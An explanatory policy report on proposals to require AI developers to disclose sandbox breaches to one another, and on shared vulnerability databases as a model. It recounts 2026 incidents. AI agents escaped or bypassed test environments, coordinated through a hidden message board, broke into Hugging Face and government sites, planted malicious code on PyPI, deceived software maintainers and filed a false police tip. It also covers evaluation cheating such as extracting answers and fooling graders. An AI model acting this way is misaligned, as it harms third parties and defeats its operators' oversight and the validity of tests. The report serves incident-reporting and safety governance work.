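# Mandatory disclosure of AI sandbox breaches between developers, and shared vulnerability databases as a model

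## What disclosure between developers means and why it is proposed

Mandatory disclosure between AI developers is a proposed legal duty. A company that builds advanced AI models would have to tell other such companies, directly or through a central body, when one of its models escapes a test environment and reaches computer systems it had no permission to use. The idea gained support in 2026. In July, OpenAI announced that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Google, Meta and Anthropic have since acknowledged that their own models entered real systems during tests, according to *AI agents are going rogue* in Tom's Guide.

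Several places already had incident-reporting laws, but the public did not learn of these events through them. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, by the AI governance think tank GovAI, traced the news to independent researchers, government testers, the companies whose systems the agents had entered, and the developers' own announcements. GovAI took this as a sign of important gaps in the laws.

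People who want a stronger system often point to Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a shared public list that gives each known software flaw one identifier. In March 2026, months before the Hugging Face breach, Lockheed Martin and the AI Policy Network asked the US government for a similar database of AI vulnerabilities, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026).

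### Agents, sandboxes and capability tests

Unlike a chatbot, which returns text, an AI agent pairs a model with software that lets it act. It can run programs, open web pages, send messages or log in to accounts, and it works through many steps towards a goal that a person has set. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) use roughly this definition in their voluntary guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (October 2026). They call such a system a "super intelligence agent", because US federal documents since autumn 2026 have used "super intelligence" in place of "AI".

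A sandbox is a computing environment meant to keep a program or agent from reaching anything outside it. It can contain copies of things an agent would use in the real world, such as a mock company network or a practice form, so that mistakes do no harm.

Developers use sandboxes for capability tests, which measure what a model can do. These tests cover hacking, since developers need to know before release what a criminal could do with the model. Typically the developer places a deliberately flawed system inside the sandbox and instructs the agent to break in. For the test, developers reduce the safeguards that a released model carries, such as training to refuse requests for help with an attack. They do this because safeguards can fail after release, and because a score obtained with them in place may reflect how often the model refuses more than how well it can hack.

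As a result, a very capable model is told to hack with its safeguards lowered, and little but the sandbox separates it from everyone else's computers. CISA said the guidance was particularly for unreleased agents of this kind, in a statement included in The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The agencies also advise operators to design their security expecting agents to frequently find and exploit misconfigurations.

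A sandbox breach happens when an agent reaches a system, network or account outside the boundary its operator intended, whether or not it had to break through a barrier. Meta said that its incident involved no "sandbox escape", because an outside testing firm had given the model internet access by mistake. That distinction makes little difference to the company whose systems the model then altered.

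### Vulnerabilities, near misses and incidents

Suppose a developer hires an evaluator (a company or public body that tests models), and one of the evaluator's test machines has an unintended internet connection. The connection is a vulnerability, a weakness that exists whether or not anyone exploits it. An agent solves a hacking test on that machine using only what is inside the sandbox, and an engineer notices the connection the next morning. This is a near miss, because nothing happened outside the sandbox but there was a foreseeable risk that something would. If the agent had used the connection to reach a small retailer's server and copy its customer records, the event would have been an incident, specifically a sandbox breach.

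People confuse vulnerabilities, incidents and near misses, which causes practical problems. Closing the connection fixes the vulnerability, and the same simple fix works for anyone else whose machines share the setting. The incident has a date, a victim and a chain of causes that somebody must reconstruct. Closing the connection does not explain why an agent instructed to attack a practice target went on to attack a shop. The near miss has no victim to complain, so nobody beyond the developer and the evaluator will hear of it unless one of them discloses it. CVE lists vulnerabilities, but much of what AI developers would have to disclose consists of incidents and near misses, which weakens the comparison with software security.

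An AI incident also differs from an ordinary cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or its data is the target. The US agencies have coined the term "control incident" for cases where the AI system is the source. In a control incident, an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits or human oversight its operator imposed, even if nothing outside the developer is harmed. One event can be both kinds of incident, as when an agent breaks into a stranger's server, but it need not be. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) gives the example of an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice form but instead filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live US State Department website. Nobody had hacked the model, and the department said that its systems were never compromised. The Technology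 Policy Institute notes that Anthropic and Microsoft had both told NIST earlier in the year that the existing federal definitions do not fit an authorised agent that causes harm.

### Who can use the information

Four audiences might hear about the break-in at the retailer, and each could do something different with the news.

The retailer is the affected party. It can shut the agent out, find out which records the agent copied or changed, repair the damage and warn its customers. To do this, it needs to be told quickly and to have the developer's own records of what the agent did. The agencies therefore ask developers to give affected parties' security staff timelines and transcripts, and to notify organisations whose systems an agent only passed through, according to the summary in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. A retailer is unlikely to be watching for such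 an event. The co-founder of the security company Mitiga complained in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* in December that the agencies had addressed their guidance mainly to organisations that train or test agents, although none of the known victims was doing either when an agent reached it.

A government can compare the retailer's case with reports from other companies, warn whole industries, open an investigation or change the law. LawAI, a legal research group, argues that companies know far more than governments about AI and its risks, and that requiring them to report serious events helps close that gap. Hoefer adds that a body of reports would help officials distinguish new kinds of failure from those that ordinary cybersecurity already handles. But a government, unlike another developer, can also punish the company that reports, which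 affects what companies are willing to put in writing.

Other developers have the most specific use for the information. They can check their own test machines for the same connection, ask the same evaluator what else it misconfigured, search their logs for earlier runs on the same set-up, and pause tests until they have an answer. For this they need to know the technical cause in some detail, but not the retailer's name.

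Public disclosure reaches customers, researchers, insurers and courts. Insurers could learn which precautions reduce risk, Hoefer suggests, and courts could separate failures that a company should have foreseen from new ones. Public announcements also reach other developers, but they have contained too little detail to replace a separate channel. The security company Manifold Security examined 59 publicly reported incidents in which agents took harmful actions their operators had not intended. According to its figures in IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*, only 24% of the incidents came with a full account of the root cause, and 12% with the exact model and version. An engineer at a rival company who reads such an announcement often can't tell what to check.

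The federal guidance has separate practices for affected parties, government and the public. It has none for other developers, but it recommends sharing lessons with model developers, evaluators and infrastructure providers.

### The case for telling other developers

Competing AI developers use the same evaluators. In August, Muncaster (2026) reported in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* that models from both Anthropic and OpenAI had acted against real people and organisations during tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute. One evaluator's mistake can therefore expose several companies' models to the same danger. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by the testing firm Irregular. According to TechRadar, a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an evaluation partner left test machines connected to the live internet while the models' instructions described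 an offline simulation.

Developers also build their test environments from much of the same software, including widely used operating systems, cloud services and open-source packages, so a flaw that lets an agent out of one company's sandbox may be present in another's. Their training methods overlap too, since they reward models for completing long and difficult tasks. OpenAI attributed the Hugging Face breach to misaligned behaviour, meaning that its agents pursued their task in ways the company never intended. A competitor that trains its models in much the same way has reason to check them for the same behaviour.

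It is unclear whether a warning from another developer would have prevented any of the 2026 incidents. Google, Meta and Anthropic all traced theirs to misconfigured test environments that were connected to the internet. A notice telling everyone to check for such a connection would have taken little effort to send, but a competent operator should already know to check. OpenAI's agents actively worked around their restrictions, and a company with a different network would need a much fuller account to learn from that incident. No developer appears to have published a case in which another's warning stopped a breach. For now, the argument for disclosure rests on how similar the failures were and on the experience of other industries. Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) proposes a confidential exchange of AI incidents and near misses modeled on aviation, where NASA runs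 a voluntary and confidential reporting system from which the whole industry learns.

NASA's system is voluntary, so its example does not by itself justify making disclosure mandatory. The case for a mandate depends on incentives. A company that reports its own failure bears the embarrassment and legal risk, while much of the benefit goes to its competitors and the public. It can often keep quiet without anyone noticing. In an interview for *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (Buie-Moltz, 2026), Chris Parker, a professor at the University of Virginia's Darden School of Business, compared the problem to product recalls, where companies sometimes find defects that neither customers nor regulators could observe.

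The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association, is wary of compulsory disclosure. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) separates information sharing, which is continuous, runs in many directions and depends on trust, from incident reporting, in which a defined event triggers a formal notice to an authority, usually under a legal duty. Mandatory disclosure between developers would combine the two, since it would be compulsory like reporting but would go to other developers, as in sharing. The Forum warns that companies will limit what they share if taking part in a sharing scheme exposes them to reporting duties. It would leave most near misses to voluntary channels, whereas GovAI would make developers report them. The Forum's members would carry the duty, which is a reason to read its advice with some care, but its warning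 is plausible. Timothy Laseter, who also teaches at Darden, made a similar point to Buie-Moltz about harsh regulation, saying that the worst outcome would be companies hiding problems for fear that a report would automatically bring punishment or a shutdown.

Other worries apply to almost any version of the idea:

- **Cost:** investigating an event and writing it up takes engineers' time, and a duty that is too broad would bury the important reports under trivial ones.
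- **Secrecy:** an account of a failed test may tell competitors what an unreleased model can do and how its maker tests it.
- **Liability:** a candid report sets out what a company knew and when, which, as Hoefer points out, is just what a plaintiff or prosecutor would want.
- **Teaching attackers:** a description exact enough for a developer to fix a flaw may be exact enough for a criminal to exploit it wherever the flaw remains.

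### The position in December 2026

As of December 2026, no regime combines mandatory reporting of sandbox breaches with routine sharing among developers. OpenAI notified the European Union's authorities of the Hugging Face breach, but GovAI notes that the EU's rules do not require developers to share the lessons routinely across the industry. California has a reporting law, but officials there said the same breach fell below its threshold. Developers do share information voluntarily under an agreement that the Frontier Model Forum's member firms signed in March 2025. The Forum has piloted this sharing among Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It credits the sharing with concrete safety improvements in the first year but does not describe any of them in its brief.

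The US federal government has moved towards requiring disclosure but has not yet created a working duty. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) first reported in October that the White House's AI task force was demanding reports from developers. The task force called disclosure a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step, but its statement named no penalties or means of enforcement, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). An accord between President Trump and the heads of the leading AI companies is also non-binding, according to *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني* in the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk News.

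At the 12 November meeting of Trump's AI task force, vice chair Emil Michael described progress on national standards for reporting safety incidents and sharing cybersecurity information, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. The standards were not yet in place. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans a community in which organisations would exchange lessons from AI incidents, and that it intends to study what information they need to share.

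## The 2026 breaches and how long disclosure took

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its production infrastructure and reached some internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face did not yet know whose agent it was. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer, to find out whether its own data was safe. It did not work out until 20 July that the agents were probably its own.

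OpenAI reconstructed the episode day by day in a later technical report. Its agents were taking a hacking test in a sandbox meant to keep them off the internet. On 8 July they reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied the sandbox with approved packages. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the test answers. Between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of its production systems, took administrator-level control of a group of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the activity. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI already sells, also took part, with its safeguards reduced.

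In a 28 July update to its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services during the same episode, and a few more accounts in other tests. It was still notifying the owners of those services eight days after it had told Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also disclosed a separate case on 20 July, in which an unreleased model left its sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub.

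OpenAI's technical report lists two months of warning signs before the Hugging Face breach. In May its agents began leaving notes for one another in a shared store of software packages, at first to ask for files they could not reach. The notes grew into a message board. Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using the board and agents accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to the hacking test, but the staff on call advised that it did not need to be stopped. After a second alert on 5 July, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of the package software.

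OpenAI then roughly followed good software security practice. It took the compromised system offline, blocked the flaw and on 6 July reported it to JFrog, the company that makes the software. Tests resumed on 7 July, and the next day agents got out through a different flaw in the same software. JFrog needed to know about the flaw, but another AI developer would have benefited more from knowing that agents were pooling what they learned in order to get out. OpenAI's own incident response leaders had not yet understood this. OpenAI now accepts that some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

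Accounts of how long the break-in lasted differ, mostly because they count from different starting points. Hugging Face first said the agent moved through its systems over a weekend, according to SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*. This fits OpenAI's dates for the compromise itself, since 11 July was a Saturday. ThreatCluster's *AI-Driven Intrusion at Hugging Face* (2026) gives 4.5 days and about 17,600 actions. The 4.5 days probably include the agents' preparations, because counting back from 13 July gives 8 or 9 July, when the agents were first reaching the internet. OpenAI says the agents took under 13 hours to go from running code in one part of Hugging Face's systems to controlling several clusters of servers.

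The week mentioned in a headline in iTnews' *Weekly Security Wrap* (2026) is how long OpenAI took to notice the compromise, according to unnamed sources. By OpenAI's own dates, it noticed eight days after the compromise began and six days after it ended. The alert that led to the discovery concerned agents moving around inside OpenAI's own network, and at first nobody connected it with Hugging Face.

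### Anthropic, Meta and the evaluator Irregular

OpenAI announced its role on 21 July. Two days later, Anthropic began searching the records of its hacking tests for anything similar. It reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could have obtained internet access, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). By 24 July it had found three incidents, across six runs, in which Claude models had entered the live systems of three outside organisations.

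In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the test's fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 left harmful code on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, where it was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and the model then entered more of that company's infrastructure. An internal research model broke into a third company's application and stopped only when it concluded that the target was real.

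All three incidents happened in test environments belonging to Irregular, Anthropic's partner. A misunderstanding between the two companies had left machines that were supposed to be offline connected to the internet. Neither company noticed until July. Anthropic concedes that either could have caught the problem by checking the connections before the tests or reading the logs more thoroughly afterwards.

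Anthropic's search had also missed some transcripts. In August, while gathering material for the independent evaluation organisation METR, the company found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. Anthropic later traced all four incidents to environments built by the same partner, so Irregular's environments account for all seven runs. Meta also blamed Irregular for mistakenly putting Meta's model online.

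The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* treats this as a problem in the evaluation supply chain rather than four independent model failures. That fairly explains how the models got online, but not why they kept attacking. In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures than to training failures, because the models appeared to believe everything they encountered was simulated. It has since withdrawn much of that explanation. When researchers re-ran Mythos 5 from points within the original transcript and gave it clearer signs that its targets were real, it mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now says its models reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly.

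Anthropic also changed its description of the harm. In July it wrote that Opus 4.7 had extracted credentials and gained access to a database. In the later assessment it added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Anthropic says its first analysis of the models' behaviour was limited because it wanted to disclose quickly. Six days after finding the incidents, it could tell other developers to check for open connections but could not yet reliably explain why the models had behaved as they did.

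### The UK AI Security Institute's tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave its agents internet access while testing seven models on two simulated networks in 122 runs. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of those runs took 19 actions against real people and organisations between 25 and 28 July. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and deceived its maintainers, one of whom refused the code. AISI has found no resulting harm.

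AISI's security monitoring detected unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July, and staff shut down every run within about an hour. The institute briefed the UK's National Cyber Security Centre later that day, according to Pinsent Masons. AISI told GitHub, where much of the activity took place, before publishing its account on 4 August.

Anthropic stopped its own hacking tests on 23 July, and by 24 July it knew that Mythos 5 had broken into a real company's systems during a test. AISI's agents began acting against real people on 25 July, and AISI continued its tests until 28 July. Neither organisation mentions in its public account any warning from Anthropic to AISI between 24 and 28 July.

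A warning that Mythos 5, one of the models under test, had already broken into a company during another evaluator's test would have been a strong reason for AISI to reconsider giving its agents open internet access. AISI admits that it had judged such access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough. Even so, a warning might have changed nothing, because AISI already knew that its agents were online and had not halted the tests after OpenAI's public announcement of 21 July.

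### Government websites

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI reviewed its earlier tests and training, and in mid-August it found more cases. According to News' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026), in June OpenAI's models had accessed the websites of four Australian public bodies without authorisation: Services Australia, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, Victoria's health department and the crime statistics bureau of New South Wales.

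A model researching spending on skin medicines went beyond the public part of a Medicare statistics service at Services Australia. It reached internal files, credentials and aggregate figures, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed individual patients' records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the case public on 24 September. OpenAI apologised five days later and conceded that it should have responded better.

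OpenAI confirmed in September that its agents had interfered with sites run by the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*. The research lab Transluce recorded a failed attempt on the US Education Department's site by agents it thought were linked to OpenAI, according to The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*.

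Anthropic disclosed a milder group of cases in October. Claude Haiku 4.5 had been told to carry out example tasks on random web pages. It came across a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and submitted a false tip through its form, but a spam filter caught the tip before any investigator saw it. Other agents sent the State Department the 20 incomplete visa applications described earlier. Mythos 5 took data from a government property map without permission and from a state agency's site without paying the required fee.

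Anthropic said these cases had minimal real-world impact, NDTV Profit reported in *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*. The Philadelphia police, who had received a false statement about a killing, called the delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable.

### How the agents got out

OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face by escaping a sandbox that was meant to be closed. They used a flaw in the package software that neither OpenAI nor JFrog knew about. Other developers using the same software would have needed to hear about the flaw, while those using different software could have learned only from how the agents behaved.

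Somebody had misconfigured the barrier in Irregular's environments, so the agents did not have to break through it. Google also traced its incident to a misconfigured environment. This is the easiest cause for other developers to act on, since they can test for an open connection before every run. Anthropic now asks its evaluators to run this test (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

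An operator can also leave a route to the outside open for a good reason but permit too much on it. Engineers often control such routes with an allowlist, a list of approved destinations or actions, which can be too broad. OpenAI doesn't use that term for any of its cases, but one looks similar. It ran a controlled gateway for work that needed material from the web, and on 26 May agents used it to create a repository on Hugging Face and run a small application there. OpenAI has no evidence that this led to the July break-in, but its agents were publishing on Hugging Face's platform more than six weeks before the company detected an intrusion.

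AISI deliberately gave its agents full internet access. OpenAI and Anthropic seem to have done much the same in many of the government website cases, since the tasks involved looking things up or using live pages. A network check would find nothing wrong in such a test, because the only boundary is what the operator intends the agent to do, and the agent may not have been told. AISI had not told its agents to leave real people alone, because it had not been clear that models trained to behave well needed that instruction.

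Anthropic now wants the limits of every test written as instructions to the model. If a model is told "You do not have internet access" and the connection turns out to be live, the statement is false and may persuade the model that whatever it finds is fake. The instruction "You should not access the internet" would still apply.

### How long each step took

All dates are in 2026. The figures in brackets are days since the event began, with a range where only the month of the event is known.

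| Case | Event | Found by developer or tester | Affected party told | Government told | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19 July (8); linked to Hugging Face 20 July (9) | 20 July (9) | EU authorities, date unknown | By Hugging Face 16 July (5); by OpenAI 21 July (10) |
| Anthropic, three organisations | Earliest in April | 24 July (85–114) | Two on 27 July (88–117); third not yet reached on 30 July | Unknown | 30 July (91–120) |
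| Anthropic, fourth case | January | August (182–242) | Date unknown | Unknown | After 31 August (at least 213) |
| AISI, GitHub and its users | 25–28 July | 28 July (3) | GitHub before publication, date unknown | 28 July (3) | 4 August (10) |
| OpenAI, four Australian bodies | June | Mid-August (about 46–75) | Date unknown | Date unknown | By Albanese 24 September (86–115); by OpenAI 29 September (91–120) |
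| Anthropic, Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September (72) | 7 October (81) | White House, 9 October (83) | 9 October (83) |
| Anthropic, State Department | Unknown | Late September | Date unknown | White House, 9 October | About 9 October |

The reported figure of 72 days to detect the false homicide tip is correct, based on police dates given in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. Anthropic took another nine days to tell the police.

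OpenAI reportedly took 84 days to notify Australia. That figure is plausible, but confirming it would require the exact start date in June and the date OpenAI told the Australian government. Eighty-four days from a date in June ends between 24 August and 22 September, after OpenAI found the activity and before Albanese announced it. Fortune's *Expressed my disappointment* (2026) puts the wait before disclosure at nearly three months, which is consistent with 84 days.

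In most of these cases, most of the delay came before anyone at the developer knew what had happened. Anthropic contacted the organisations it could reach within three days of finding the July incidents, but the earliest was by then about three months old. A legal deadline that runs from discovery would not have shortened most of that wait. It would also have left most of the Philadelphia police's wait unchanged, since they could have heard at most nine days sooner.

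In the Australian case, by contrast, a short deadline could have removed much of the wait. Up to 40 days passed between OpenAI's discovery and Albanese's announcement, although OpenAI must have told the government at some point in between.

How quickly a breach was detected depended heavily on whether anyone was watching. AISI's monitoring was not designed to follow tests in real time, but AISI noticed within three days that data was leaving the network. Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests in real time, but it generally used automated reviews of a sample of transcripts afterwards. Of the affected organisations, Hugging Face detected its own intruder, but the two that Anthropic managed to reach in July had noticed nothing.

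Announcements by other companies did speed up detection. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to start a review, which found three breaches that Anthropic had missed for up to three months. Anthropic then told the victims it could reach. OpenAI had linked its own agents to the Hugging Face breach partly because Hugging Face had already disclosed it and could compare findings with OpenAI.

Outsiders still lack some of the dates they need to judge the companies' conduct. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, published by the Office of Rep. Casar, members of Congress asked for a complete timeline of the three July incidents. They also complained that the company had declined to provide information they had already requested.

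### Why the counts of incidents differ

Organizations count AI agent incidents differently, so their published totals can't simply be added together. Anthropic counts four incidents across seven test runs. AISI counts one incident, made up of 19 actions in 10 runs, and says the 19 were not separate incidents. OpenAI treats the Hugging Face episode as a single incident even though its agents also used accounts on four other services.

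The wider catalogues cover much more than sandbox breaches. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* listed 44 cases when counted before the July disclosures. METR includes a case if an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention, whether or not the agent reached anyone else's computer. Manifold Security's 59 incidents also don't have to involve an outside system. A model that deletes its user's files could appear in both lists without leaving its sandbox.

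Rates are just as hard to compare. The six runs in Anthropic's first review were about one in 23,500 of the total, and AISI's 10 runs were about one in 12. However, AISI's agents all had open internet access, while Anthropic's total includes any run in which a model could have obtained it. At AISI, Mythos 5 acted outside its limits in nine of 43 runs, or about 21%.

The choice of unit would also affect how many reports a law required. AISI's four days in July would produce one report if the law required one per incident, 10 if it required one per run and 19 if it required one per action.

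## Deciding whether an event counts: breach, evaluation manipulation and lateral movement

A developer that finds something odd in a test log has to decide whether to report it, often before anyone knows why the model acted as it did. The US government's definitions come from guidance that NIST, the NSA and CISA published in October 2026. The guidance is voluntary, but lawyers writing for National Law Review expect its definitions to shape contracts, insurance questionnaires and litigation.

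### The federal definitions

NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as one or more agents taking "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise limits imposed by their operator. The limits may be policies, controls or security measures, and may be "explicit or implicit". They may define the agent's task or ensure human oversight. A control incident can happen during development, testing or ordinary use, whether or not it affects anyone outside the operator. A control near miss is an occurrence that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one.

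Earlier government work on AI incidents concentrated on AI systems as targets, whereas a control incident has the AI system as its source. According to SecurityWeek, a 2024 CISA exercise dealt with events that jeopardised an AI system, other systems it enabled or the information stored on them. Defining an incident by its source changes who has to notice and report it. The July breach was a cybersecurity incident for Hugging Face and a control incident for OpenAI, and at first neither company could see the whole event. Some of the agencies' examples of control incidents, such as unauthorised payments and misuse of physical machinery, need not involve hacking.

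Existing federal law counts an event that "imminently jeopardizes" a system as a cybersecurity incident, but the definition of a control incident excludes imminent risks, which count only as near misses.

The agencies set no threshold for "significant". They tie severity to what the agent did and how much it affected internal or external systems, leave severity scores to future work, and ask each organisation to write its own criteria. Two developers could therefore read the same log and disagree about whether the event counts. Without a threshold, almost any forbidden shortcut in a test would be a control incident.

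The agencies define an action as "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an adversarial source directed the agent to take it. In April, Anthropic disclosed that an early version of Claude Mythos had escaped a sandbox with no internet connection and found a way to email a researcher about it, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic had told the model to try to escape, so this was not a control incident. The definition also excludes actions directed by an attacker. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use* (2026) describes a July 2025 update to Amazon's Q coding assistant that included an instruction to delete files and shut down cloud servers. An agent that obeyed would have been acting on instructions.

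Hacking tests are harder to classify because the operator tells the agent to attack something. When Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, a literal reader could say that it had followed its instructions. The definition works better if an instruction covers only the target the operator meant. Otherwise, nothing the agent did in a carelessly worded test could count as a control incident.

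An explicit limit is one the operator has stated. Fortune reports that OpenAI told an internal model to post benchmark results to a Slack channel, but that the model bypassed its sandbox restrictions and posted them to GitHub. An implicit limit is one the operator took for granted. AISI had not told its agents to leave real people alone, so their 19 actions in July count only because the definition includes implicit limits.

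Counting violations of implicit limits stops operators from reducing their number of incidents by writing fewer rules. But it also lets an operator decide afterwards what it had meant to forbid. A boundary written down before the test is much better evidence of what the operator intended than someone's later recollection. The guidance therefore partly addresses the problem by advising operators to tell agents clearly what their task and restrictions are, and to define each agent's intended security boundary.

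These categories may still change. MeriTalk reports that NIST is considering dividing its main incident-response guidance into a part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and possibly a second part on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. The second part would group misuse with unintended actions, whereas the October definition separates actions by whether someone instructed them.

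### Boundary or barrier

Whether an event is a sandbox breach depends on the boundary the operator intended. Lawmakers could use a narrower test that counts only events in which the agent defeated a barrier.

A barrier test has some appeal because investigators can often prove that an agent exploited a flaw, and these cases reveal more about what the model can do. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), a LawAI commentary, lists the difficulty of escaping OpenAI's sandbox among the facts people need to judge how worrying the Hugging Face breach was.

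The barrier and boundary tests give different results when a sandbox is misconfigured. Claude models entered three organisations' live systems from Irregular's machines. A boundary test counts this as a breach, along with the incidents at Google and Meta. A barrier test excludes the Claude case because the models had no barrier to defeat, and it would probably exclude the Google and Meta incidents for the same reason.

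A barrier test would also reward carelessness. A developer with a weak sandbox would have fewer breaches to report than one with a strong one, and a developer with no sandbox would have none. The test would also count the Mythos escape, even though the model did what Anthropic had asked.

The federal agencies favour judging an event by whether the agent crossed a boundary, since their examples of control incidents include an agent exploiting a misconfiguration that a person introduced by mistake. A report should still record whether the agent broke through a barrier, because developers fix a flawed barrier differently from a connection that should not have existed.

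The main difficulty with a boundary test is proving what the operator intended. This is fairly easy for Irregular's machines, because the models' instructions described an offline simulation, but harder when an operator allows access to the open web. Claude Haiku 4.5 did wrong by submitting a false tip on the Philadelphia police site, not by visiting it. The false tip looks like a control incident without a sandbox breach, so a law limited to sandbox breaches could miss it.

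### Lateral movement by a developer's own agent

MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods run by the US non-profit MITRE, uses "lateral movement" for the techniques an adversary uses to enter and control remote systems on a network. In practice, the adversary moves from a system they have already entered to others on the same network or a connected one.

Hugging Face's account fits that definition well. An agent came in from outside, gained higher privileges and moved laterally through the company's internal infrastructure, according to Axios. OpenAI used the same term for its agents' earlier movements inside its own research environment, in a statement quoted in ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*, but the definition needs some adjustment to cover those movements.

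An outside attacker has no right to be on any system in the network, but OpenAI had put its agents on its own network and given them machines to work on. For a developer's own agent, events therefore have to be classified by whether the agent has crossed the intended boundary. Using the assigned machines is normal activity, reaching the first system beyond them is a sandbox breach, and moving from there to other systems is lateral movement. The definition also has to drop the word "adversary", because a requirement of hostility might exclude OpenAI's agents. OpenAI says they were trying to complete cybersecurity tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

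An agent can also continue an earlier agent's intrusion without working with it. Axios reports that in a separate OpenAI test run, another internal model found access material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to create a new administrator credential. If OpenAI linked its record of that run to the earlier agents' breach, other developers could see that stopping an agent does not necessarily end the intrusion it began.

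Movement inside a developer's own network is easy to leave out of a law because it may harm nobody else, but it can also expose data outside the network. OpenAI's agents gained administrator-level access to part of its cloud infrastructure and reached credentials for several internal systems. They also obtained keys and credentials that exposed some internal data to the public internet, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) treats the compromise of its own research infrastructure and of Hugging Face's systems as a single incident.

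Days before agents entered Hugging Face's production systems, OpenAI discovered that the agents controlled its package software. A rule that counted only movement through an affected party's network would have excluded that discovery. The federal definition can cover it because a control incident does not have to affect an outsider.

The network a model tries to get into sometimes belongs to an evaluator. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a hacking test that AISI had accidentally made impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's test infrastructure, which triggered a security alert. AISI reports no damage or leak, but says the attempt could have succeeded against less secure infrastructure. On its own, the failed attempt looks like a near miss. But the model had already gone outside its task by using the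 external service, so the whole event is an incident if AISI considers it significant.

### What counts as evaluation manipulation

Evaluation manipulation is conduct by a model that makes a test result misstate its ability or behaviour. The term has no settled legal definition, but several organisations that test models have defined "cheating":

- METR (2026), in its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, counts a model as cheating if it improves its performance by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows.
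- AISI counts any forbidden or out-of-scope action that a model takes to reach a goal by a shortcut.
- Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, written for NIST's AI centre, ask whether the model solved the task in a way that undermines the validity of the measurement.

None of these definitions requires intent to deceive. But they all concern ways of succeeding at a test, so they do not naturally cover a model that does badly on purpose.

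A model takes answers when it finds the solution instead of working it out. In METR's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. Hamin and Edelman found models searching the internet for published solutions to hacking puzzles. The Hugging Face breach was an extreme case of the same behavior.

A model can also deceive the grader, meaning the person or program that scores its work. Arnold and Llerena recount a METR case in which a model was supposed to update a web app but took a screenshot of a fake version instead. An automated grader may also accept work that a person would reject. Hamin and Edelman found that models got credit for crashing a server when the task was to exploit a particular flaw in it.

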